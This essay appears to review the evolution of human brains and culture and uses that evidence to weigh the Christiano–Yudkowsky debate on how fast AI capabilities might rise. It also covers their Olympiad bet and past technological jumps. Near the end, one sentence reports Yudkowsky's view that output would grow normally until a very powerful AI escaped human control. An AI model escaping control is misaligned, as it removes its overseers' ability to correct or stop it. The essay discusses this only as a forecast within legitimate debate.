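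The time larger brains took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard they were to evolve. Du and colleagues suggest that selection favoured larger brains only in episodes, separated by pauses too short to show up in the fossil record. If so, brains may have grown faster in later species only because selection was stronger or more consistent, a possibility Yudkowsky allowed.

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, suggest one way that selection could have kept going for so long. They distinguish a problem of fixed size, which a species can solve once, from a problem that grows because of the species' own response to it, such as an arms race between clever rivals. This feedback resembles the cascade that Yudkowsky described in 2008, and it would also explain why the human case is unusual. They cite a survey of 251 series of fossil measurements in which sustained change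 in one direction was the best description of only 5 per cent, or 13 per cent with more sensitive methods.

Some researchers doubt that selection pushed steadily towards larger brains. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, compared 63 fossil skulls of our genus with 24 recent ones. Random change received 96 per cent of the statistical support as the explanation for the main change in braincase shape on the line leading to *H. sapiens*, and steady directional selection received less than 4 per cent. The best model for the braincase's overall size was variation around a stable average.

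The percentages make this evidence look stronger than it is, because each lineage contained at most six groups of skulls and the method favours simple models unless a complex one fits much better. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they may not have enough data to test more complicated patterns, such as bursts of selection. They also suggest that brains grew when constraints on their size eased, for instance because cooking made food more nutritious.

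*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species. In the model, brains expand without any direct selection for brain size, because brain size is genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles, which affects fertility. The link arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what seems to be cumulative culture. Yudkowsky had inferred from brain growth that the advantages of larger brains outweighed their disadvantages. The model fits the fossils but may not describe what happened. Even so, it shows that brain growth is not conclusive evidence for his inference.

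### When growth stopped

Human brains reached their present size long before anyone farmed or wrote. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, have volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, well within today's range.

*When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) argued that brains have shrunk in the last 3,000 years, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on what others knew. *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (Villmoare and Grabowski, 2022) objected that the first paper's sample was badly unbalanced across time. Of its 987 specimens, 578 came from the most recent century and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the *H. sapiens* skulls by century, the drop disappeared, and they found no significant trend over the past 300,000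 years.

Others still think that brains shrank, though not necessarily so recently. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at about 10 per cent over the last 10,000 years, and Tattersall and colleagues' averages imply about 11 per cent since the ice age. Whichever side is right, people invented farming, writing and science without any increase in brain size, which is the clearest case in the human record of a late jump in what people achieved.

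Brains may still have changed in other ways. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The Evolution of Modern Human Brain Shape*, studied 20 *H. sapiens* fossils and found that the rounded brain shape typical of people today emerged only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows how much this mattered for thinking.

### More neurons or better wiring

Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference between chimpanzees and people to better wiring. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has put more weight on the number of neurons. She helped develop a way to count them, in which researchers turn brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that come from neurons, and count a sample.

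In 2009 her group reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample this small is compatible with a true average from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Heavier brains did not clearly have more neurons. A 1,014-gram brain had about 72 billion, while a 1,403-gram brain had about 63 billion.

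Differences between species are much larger than this uncertainty. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected share of those neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They conclude that it is an ordinary primate brain in its proportions and remarkable mainly for its total number of neurons.

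Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent brain has to become about 35 times as large to hold ten times as many neurons, because its neurons get bigger too, while a primate brain has to become only about 11 times as large. Our ancestors therefore inherited a type of brain that could gain neurons fairly efficiently as it grew. This favours a gradual rise in ability, since no new kind of brain had to appear between apes and humans.

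However, the number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, while the long-finned pilot whale's has an estimated 37 billion. Pilot whales are clever, but they have nothing like human technology, and their lack of hands is only one possible reason.

The dispute over wiring has centred on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning. *The prefrontal cortex* cites early measurements in which the region covers 29 per cent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and 11.5 per cent in rhesus monkeys. More recent work finds that the region's share of brain tissue is 1.2 to 1.7 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. On these figures, human evolution changed the brain's proportions as well as its size.

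*The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports, however, that the human prefrontal cortex has only 7.6 per cent of all cortical neurons, much the same as the 8 per cent in comparable areas of the mouse brain. But it defines the prefrontal cortex narrowly, as only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain.

Both findings could be correct. The region could take up more space without having a larger share of the neurons if each neuron had more connections. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* reports that researchers have attributed the expansion to greater connectivity, not necessarily to more neurons. If so, Yudkowsky would be partly right about wiring, although more connections are not the same as a better algorithm.

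The genetic changes behind a much larger brain need not have been complicated. Early in development, the cells that later produce neurons multiply by dividing in two, so two extra rounds of division would give four times as many of these cells. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation that prolonged growth before birth may explain much of the human brain's size.

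Some genes that affect this process exist only in humans and their extinct relatives. The best-studied example is *ARHGAP11B*, which began as a partial copy of an older gene after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A change to a single DNA letter gave it a new effect on the cells that produce neurons. When Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex.

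Another candidate is DUF1220, a short stretch of protein-coding DNA. Humans have about 270 copies of it and chimpanzees have about 125. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that the extra copies drove the increase in neurons across monkeys, apes and humans, but much of the evidence is correlational.

These findings make a genetic threshold more believable, because they show how a small change could have a large effect on the brain. But none of them shows that one change produced human intelligence. Neanderthals also had *ARHGAP11B*, and the fossils show that brains took about two million years to reach their present size.

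### Apes and small children on the same tests

Brain measurements cannot show how much better humans are at thinking than apes, and comparisons between educated adults and apes mix up ability with schooling. To reduce the effect of schooling, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested children aged two and a half, who could talk but had learned little from formal teaching. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, they report giving the same tasks to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

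The children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent on tasks about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing the right tool. The orangutans averaged 59 per cent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or understanding a pointing gesture, the children averaged about 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 per cent and the orangutans 33 per cent.

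Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special set of social skills that appear early and let children learn from the people around them. If so, the gap in individual reasoning might start small and widen as children absorb what others know. That would fit a threshold in social learning better than a large, general leap in intelligence.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the apes. In a reply, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) pointed out that the children interacted with a member of their own species and the apes did not. This matters most for the social tasks, on which the whole argument depends. The children were also still far from adult, so their equal scores on the physical tasks are weak evidence of how adult humans and adult apes would compare without any culture.

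### Stone tools and the "human revolution"

Archaeologists once thought that modern behaviour appeared suddenly about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. In Europe, cave paintings, carved figures, ornaments and new kinds of tools turn up within a fairly short time. Richard Klein, an American archaeologist, suggested that a genetic change had reorganised the brain. Such a change would have been the kind of threshold Yudkowsky had in mind.

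McBrearty and Brooks (2000) rejected this account in *The Revolution That Wasn't*. They reviewed evidence from Africa and found that the supposed novelties appeared there much earlier and at different times. Blades and ground pigment went back about 280,000 years, shellfishing and long-distance exchange about 140,000, and bone tools about 100,000. This record looks more gradual than the European one, which looks abrupt largely because people arrived in Europe with habits their ancestors had developed elsewhere.

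Tattersall and colleagues still argue that symbolic thought began fairly late. *H. sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago, but they date the first clear signs of symbolic thought to around 100,000 years ago. They suggest that the species already had a suitable brain and began to use it differently after people invented language. The dates fit this account, but language leaves no direct trace, and older symbolic objects may have rotted away or still be buried.

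Stone lasts much better, so it allows a longer comparison. In *3.3 Million Years of Stone Tool Complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the distinct steps needed to make each kind of tool and compared the totals with a baseline of one to six steps, drawn from the tools of other primates and from experiments in which people worked stone. Tools more than 1.8 million years old stayed within the baseline. Tools made from then until about 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and later ones took five to 18.

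On this measure, the maximum rose by only one step in the first 2.7 million years and by 11 in the last 600,000. The later rise is steep, but archaeologists have more sites from later periods, which gives them a better chance of finding the most complicated tools. The rise began soon after the start of Gingerich's second phase of brain growth. It also coincides with the time of *H. heidelbergensis*, when, according to Tattersall and colleagues, the first throwing spears, shelters and tools with handles appeared.

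Other measures of technology follow different curves. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that the length of cutting edge people got from each kilogram of stone rose sharply until the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals, and then levelled off. Stone blades in 111 collections of artefacts became narrower and thinner over time, and shrank fastest towards the end. The greatest distance people moved stone grew about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres by the coldest part of the last ice age.

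Brain size and tools also did not always change together. Hominids made the first stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago, with no sign of matching brain growth. People began making handaxes about 1.7 million years ago and changed the basic design little for around a million years. Much later, *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species on the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, as *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes. A large brain was therefore not enough to produce rapid technical progress, and it was not always needed to make good tools.

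### Knowledge built up across generations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans succeed mainly through cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skills that build up across generations beyond what one person could invent. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate safely. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they had not inherited the knowledge needed to prepare the fern properly, and they died.

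In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich used a simple model to show how such knowledge could start to build up. Each generation of N learners tries to copy its most skilled member. The typical copy falls short by α, but results vary by β, so a few learners may do better than the person they copied. Average skill changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N), so it rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

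Suppose a group has 400 learners. If α/β is 7, the group's skills decline, because it would need about 620 learners to make progress. If people become slightly better at copying and α/β falls to 6, the group needs only about 230, and its skills grow generation after generation. A gradual improvement in learning can therefore produce a sudden change in results. The threshold is the point at which the group starts to gain skills faster than it loses them, so the brain need not cross a threshold of its own.

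Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and he argued that their population was too small to maintain complex skills. Kline and Boyd (2010) found a similar pattern in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tools, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71.

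Ten societies are a small sample, and large islands differ from small ones in other ways. *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argued that neither the archaeological record nor studies of recent hunter-gatherers support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. This criticism weakens Henrich's explanation of particular cases, but it does not affect the point that people depend on knowledge they could not have worked out for themselves.

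In experiments, skills spread much faster among children than among other primates. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) gave groups of children and other primates a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the last. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught one another, copied more and shared their rewards.

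More recent work makes the boundary less sharp. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if they collected a ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after watching.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found the same ability in bumblebees. To reach a sugar reward, a bee had to push a blue tab aside and then a red one, and no untrained bee worked this out in up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. Five of 15 bees that spent time with a trained bee then learned the whole sequence, even though nobody had rewarded them for the first step alone.

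The ability to learn something too hard to invent is therefore not the threshold that separates humans from other animals. But in both experiments people supplied the initial skill, and no animal improved on it. Chimpanzees and bees may copy too little, or too poorly, for discoveries to accumulate as they do in Henrich's model. Bumblebees also have little chance of passing even a useful trick to the next generation, because their colonies usually die within a year, leaving only young queens to start again.

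## 2018 to 2021: the objection that evolution was not selecting for what developers want

Chimpanzees can learn skills they could not invent, but they have never built up knowledge as humans have. Yudkowsky treated this gap as evidence about intelligence itself, while Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought it was mainly evidence about what evolution had been selecting for.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would probably transform the world gradually, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Human evolution looks like an exception, because after hundreds of millions of years of slow change, one lineage of apes went from simple tools to spacecraft in a few million years.

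Christiano replied that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. These abilities overlap only partly with what a chimpanzee needs to survive and raise young. There might therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology but that natural selection had never favoured because they brought too little benefit. Once circumstances changed and the abilities became more useful, they could improve very quickly.

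He gave two reasons why natural selection would miss such changes. It cannot favor skills for their future value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal.

Developers want useful systems, so unlike evolution, they select for usefulness all along. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily. Yudkowsky had raised a related possibility in 2008, that our ancestors became more curious and began to use existing brainpower differently.

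### How an ability can appear suddenly

Suppose, for example, that a species has two traits, foraging and tool-making, and its fitness is its foraging score plus a tenth of its tool-making score. In each period, natural selection improves whichever trait would add more fitness. The first improvement in foraging adds 10 points, the next adds 9, then 8, as the easy gains run out. Improving tool-making would add 25 points every time, but those are worth only 2.5 points of fitness.

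For eight periods, selection improves foraging. In the ninth, improving foraging further would add only 2 points, so selection starts improving tool-making instead. Developers who want tools would work on tool-making from the start.

| After period | Fitness under natural selection | Tool-making under natural selection | Tool-making under developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 52 | 0 | 200 |
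| 10 | 57 | 50 | 250 |
| 12 | 62 | 100 | 300 |

Fitness never jumps. Its gains shrink from 10 points a period to 3, then settle at 2.5. Tool-making stays at zero for eight periods and then climbs steeply, while the developers progress at a constant rate.

Scott Alexander offers a similar comparison in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A company designs better and better products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have set up the department sooner.

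The invented example assumes that tool-making is equally easy to improve at any time. If instead it could not improve until foraging reached 50 points, because both depend on memory and dexterity, the developers would have to spend eight periods on foraging first. Their tool-making curve would then be the same as natural selection's. Selecting directly for an ability therefore removes the jump only if that ability could have been improved from the start.

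### What a chimpanzee-sized brain could do

If Christiano is right, a chimpanzee-sized brain selected for useful work could be fairly useful. AI Impacts drew this conclusion in 2018, reasoning that selection for human-like success could probably produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that resembled humans but were somewhat less capable.

Whether this objection holds affects how much warning people would get before AI reached human level. Alexander compared the roughly seven million years since humans split from chimpanzees with 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about a year, though he called the comparison forced. If AI were only as useful as a chimpanzee a year before it reached human level, it would have had little effect on the economy by then. People would have noticed much earlier if AI were already only slightly worse than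 humans at science or programming.

Nobody has tested this objection by breeding chimpanzees for useful work, so the evidence has to come from machines. In 2021 Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee. But he accepted that both were, in a sense, more general than an animal at a similar stage of cognitive evolution, despite having much simpler "brains". In a conversation with Ngo, he also called GPT-3's abilities some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

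These concessions from Christiano's main critic support the claim that developers can get useful work from a system that lacks much of what an animal brain has. They do not show that ability would keep rising smoothly from there.

AI Impacts used the same reasoning against what it called the "hominid variation" argument, that humans' great success over closely related species suggests AI will also leap ahead. Natural selection favoured the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and AI Impacts thought it quite unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids.

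Christiano made a similar comparison with living animals. Humans are clearly better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but the difference is much less stark than in science. He suggested comparing this difference with the one between chimpanzees and gibbons, or between lemurs and squirrels. Humans have become far more numerous than any other ape, which is a large advantage by the standard of natural selection. However, most of that growth came after farming began, long after human brains reached their present size.

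A related argument is that if larger brains produced the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans, a developer might get a similar leap by adding computers. By Alexander's figures, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

AI Impacts answered that evolution had not been selecting for mathematics or spaceships in either case. It called the evidence from hominids and brain size weak, but listed findings that could make it compelling. One would be that individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental abilities that evolution had plausibly been favouring, perhaps indirectly. Another would be that human success comes mostly from better individual minds rather than from sharing inventions. It also wanted figures for how brain size relates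 to intelligence and to important skills.

In the tests, small children beat chimpanzees only on social tasks. This fits AI Impacts' suspicion that sharing knowledge matters most, but the tests don't show how much better an adult human mind is than a chimpanzee's.

### Whether chimpanzees were close to culture

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and named it "changing selection pressures". He gave a 50 per cent probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. He later explained that by simple changes he meant roughly what moderate selection for culture could produce in 100,000 years, a small fraction of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

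Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gave a rough probability that each was the most important.

He thought there was a 40 per cent chance that culture is not very useful until an animal's other mental skills are near human level. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the first mistake comes at attempt 1/(1 − p), which is attempt 10 when p is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 and 100 when it is 99. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. In that case, developers who selected for culture from the start would still see a steep rise in capability.

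A reader pointed out that some skills are much easier to copy than others. For example, catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does. Each skill could then spread quite suddenly while the total number of skills rose gradually. Ngo agreed that the copying argument was not conclusive, but thought accurate copying would matter more when one skill depends on another.

Ngo gave a 45 per cent probability to the explanation that most favours Christiano, in which culture would have been useful but natural selection did not directly favour it. Language needs a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains little. Listeners also need protection against lies, and speakers need a reason to share what they know. But chimpanzees and other animals help one another, often starting with relatives, and language might have begun in the same way. This makes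 it harder to explain why these animals lack even simple languages. Ngo still gave the explanation a high probability because he could imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

He gave the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that culture is too complicated for animals without strong general and social skills. Human infants learn language easily, perhaps because of much older adaptations. In that case, AI developers might also struggle for years to add an important skill, then add it quickly once its prerequisites were in place.

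Ngo stressed that these probabilities are guesses. They are useful mainly for separating two explanations that Christiano's argument can conflate. Chimpanzees might lack culture because selection never favoured it, or because culture was of little use to minds like theirs. Deliberately selecting for culture would remove only the first obstacle.

### Whether developers also miss simple changes

Ngo also gave only a 30 per cent chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their systems. Researchers had largely dismissed neural networks, for example, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* described their limits. Ngo suspected that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

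A reader calculated that Christiano's argument has a 15 per cent chance of holding (0.5 × 0.3) if it requires a "yes" to both questions and the answers are independent. The reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that the argument was by then several steps removed from the original question, and that with each step he was less sure it was still about the right thing.

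Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that neither question captured Christiano's point, which was about the target of the search and not how clever the search is. Suppose a student spends years on physics, then needs abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's progress in algebra is abrupt because the goal had been physics, not because the student overlooked algebra or studied badly. In Shah's view, natural selection had likewise been favouring reproduction and not culture. Even developers as short-sighted as natural selection would make steady progress in usefulness as long as they kept judging their systems by how useful they were.

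Shah also doubted that poor searching makes jumps more likely, because better understanding can produce a fundamental insight, as it did for nuclear weapons, while people who understand little may make only small improvements. Ngo answered that researchers might be clever enough to make a breakthrough but spend years looking in the wrong place. Computers would improve in the meantime, so the breakthrough would have a larger effect when it came.

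Ngo suggested a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys by always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected progress to be much smoother than it was in human evolution, and Ngo thought Christiano would agree. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the one in human evolution, because some combinations of skills might be useful only when complete.

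Shah was right that an ability can rise abruptly when selection targets something else. But targeting an ability does not guarantee smooth progress if no small step brings it closer. In the invented example, the developers gained 25 points a period only because those points were available from the beginning.

Whether a late breakthrough causes a larger jump depends on how it combines with computing power. Ngo thought that insight and computing power had once been substitutes, but that insights increasingly served to make better use of more computers. Suppose performance is C^0.5 under an old method and C^0.6 under a new one, where C is computing power. The new method is about 2.5 times as good when C is 10,000 and ten times as good when C is 10 billion. If computing power grows tenfold every year, these gains equal 0.8 and two years of progress under the old method. The later breakthrough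 causes a larger jump in this example, but it is still far smaller than the ten years that AI Impacts called substantial.

Developers may also fail to select for usefulness directly. They write the training procedure, but training determines the details of the network, which people understand poorly. Ngo pointed out that developers may have to train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The model learned to predict text, and its usefulness for other work was partly a by-product.

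Christiano had accepted that abilities can change abruptly within a training run, but he thought this would not happen across the whole field, because researchers compare finished systems and keep the useful ones. His argument therefore depends on how often people make that comparison. An unexpected skill has much more time to grow unnoticed if developers test only a finished system, or test for the wrong skills, than if they test every few weeks.

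### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky wrote comments on *Takeoff speeds* in September 2021 and then discussed them with Christiano online. The two agreed on more than the tone of the published exchange suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that natural selection had not selected either species for usefulness, and that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" if developers select for general ability.

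But he thought human evolution still showed what kinds of minds are possible. Natural selection changes relatively few genes at a time. Our ancestors' brains evolved to make handaxes and water pouches and to outwit other people, yet much the same brains later let people do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many new fields at once, whatever natural selection was favouring when the change arose.

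This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Christiano has explained away the whole human example. It is less informative about AI, because developers may reach general ability by another route. Yudkowsky himself thought that training large neural networks on huge amounts of data went through more intermediate stages than evolution did. It is also uncertain how small the change to the brain was, since human brains took millions of years to reach their present size and much of what people can do depends on knowledge passed down from earlier generations.

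Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano had no positive account of why progress would be smooth. He was right that showing that evolution and engineering differ does not establish which curve engineering will follow. If natural selection was not selecting for what developers want, the human example is weaker evidence for a jump, but it is not evidence against one. Christiano had to find that evidence elsewhere, mainly in the rarity of large jumps in past technologies.

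Yudkowsky found those precedents less reassuring than Christiano did, because an early design can contain 95 per cent of the ideas in a later one but have less than 10 per cent of its effect. For example, he said that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had used most of the same ideas and done a tenth as much business. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, likewise used mostly familiar techniques but played far better than its predecessors.

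Christiano answered that AlphaGo came from a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had written the best programs. He expected far fewer such surprises once companies were investing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, because competitors would already have found the easy improvements.

### Investing in cheetahs

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to human evolution. Yudkowsky imagined an investor who wants to produce faster animals. Unlike natural selection, the investor can look ahead a little and copy successful competitors, but would still work on improving cheetahs' muscles and tendons. Humans would look like a bad investment until they had enough general intelligence to build fast vehicles, which happened only very recently.

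This challenges Christiano's claim more directly than the complaint about smooth curves does. Selecting for usefulness usually means selecting for what is useful now. A line of research that could become extremely powerful may look worse than its rivals for years, and investors may neglect it for that reason, just as they would neglect humans in a running contest.

Christiano found the analogy confusing. He pointed out that humans are good at breeding animals, so someone trying to improve cheetahs could use human intelligence long before humans could build a car. In the same way, an early general AI might be a poor robot but could help engineers design better robots. That would make the AI profitable, so people would invest in it.

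His reply depends on early general AI being good at such work, the same assumption he made about the chimpanzee-sized brain. Christiano also agreed that his view relied on something like the claim that world-changing AI will come from a well-funded part of the field. He said that even one major AI application from a clever idea in an uncrowded area could seriously challenge his view, depending on how large the application was and how few people were working in that area.

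Yudkowsky and Christiano had already tried to judge one case. A program called EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, a version of its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed roughly four times as much. Yudkowsky thought this contradicted Christiano's view as applied to current research. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning these games from so little play, and that by his rough guesses earlier years had brought gains of about two and four times. Yudkowsky answered that the path to powerful AI might also run through something few people had worked on.

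Christiano's answer is consistent, since he could expect jumps in neglected fields and still predict none in AI's most important years. But it shows why the dispute was hard to settle, because that prediction can be tested only if people can tell in advance which fields will matter. Companies have since put enormous sums into language models, as he expected, which makes a jump from a neglected approach less likely, though still possible.

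### What is left of the evolutionary argument

Christiano's objection greatly weakens the inference from humans' sudden achievements to a sudden rise in the usefulness of AI. Alexander, who found much of the exchange inconclusive, also came to think the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight. The objection is much weaker against Yudkowsky's claim that ordinary people and geniuses have very similar minds. When a reader raised this, Christiano said his argument applied less well to differences among people, because evolution had come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

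The objection also does not address the argument from self-improvement. Christiano answered that argument separately, by claiming that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with his comparison to a nuclear chain reaction, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical but lead to very different results.

Christiano argued that if AI improves gradually, it should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, rather than when it can already double its own ability in ten seconds. Its ability would then take something like a year to double. This is a strong reason to expect the early part of a takeoff to happen at a human pace. The argument would fail if AI contributed almost nothing to research until it could do all of it, or if companies had useful systems but refused to use them for research.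 Christiano accepted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if companies refused at first and then changed their minds.

### A slow takeoff that takes only a few years

Christiano himself forecast growth that was fast by ordinary standards. He expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

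According to Alexander, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows by 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require annual growth of about 19 per cent, and doubling in one year would require 100 per cent. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff could bring more economic change in a decade than the Industrial Revolution brought in a century. Ngo noted that it would be much faster than any mainstream forecast, and thought it might be more useful to call both men's views fast. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

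*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to show what the result of the test would depend on. The model assumes that AI can replace human work completely, human output stays at 1, and AI output x grows by a factor of g each year. Total output doubles within a year when 1 + gx = 2(1 + x), which gives x = 1/(g − 2).

If AI output triples each year, total output first doubles within a year when x reaches 1. Four years earlier, x was 1/81, so total output has risen from about 1.01 to 2. With a little ordinary growth in human output, that is a four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, total output first doubles within a year when x is 1/8. It has grown by only about an eighth over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this model, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output growing roughly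 threefold a year.

Yudkowsky thought world output was the wrong thing to measure. Regulations limit house-building, medicine and self-driving cars, so AI might be able to do valuable work for years without being allowed to. He expected output to grow at about its usual rate until a very powerful AI escaped human control. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues that forecasters rely too much on economic growth. If so, AI could fail Christiano's test even if its abilities rose smoothly, because few of them had reached the market.

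Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a test that would give an answer sooner. They considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected it to grow smoothly, while Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated or leapt ahead. They also discussed whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in one year. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. But no comparable event before a catastrophe would have clearly supported Yudkowsky.

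In February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally recorded different predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem in one of the contests. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16 per cent.

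No money was at stake. They agreed that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, meaning that observers should double the odds that his way of thinking was better than Christiano's. The odds would double because Yudkowsky's prediction of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If AI had failed, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% divided by 84%).

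In 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, it worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access. Yudkowsky had made the better prediction, though his estimate may also have been too low. The result is only weak evidence about the chimpanzee argument, because either a sudden jump or several years of steady but unexpectedly fast progress could have produced it.

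## What past technologies show about jumps and adoption

Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, partly because large jumps have been rare in other technologies. Performance records show how often a technology has jumped ahead of its own trend. A sudden rise in adoption doesn't necessarily reflect such a jump, because people can switch quickly to a technology that is improving steadily.

### How often performance has jumped

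AI Impacts spent several years looking for large jumps in past technologies. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was, usually treating that trend as a straight line or an exponential. If a record stands for a century and a new one then delivers exactly the progress expected in that time, the jump is zero.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 38 trends, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. Ten events clearly broke with the earlier trend, and each brought more than a century of progress at once. Another five clearly brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. A further 48 seemed to bring at least ten years, but the earlier records were too sparse or uneven to be sure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) reports that 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one of the large,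 clear jumps.

One of these jumps came in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. The record temperature for this had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything above roughly 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. The next year another ceramic did so above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress then continued at about 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times the old rate.

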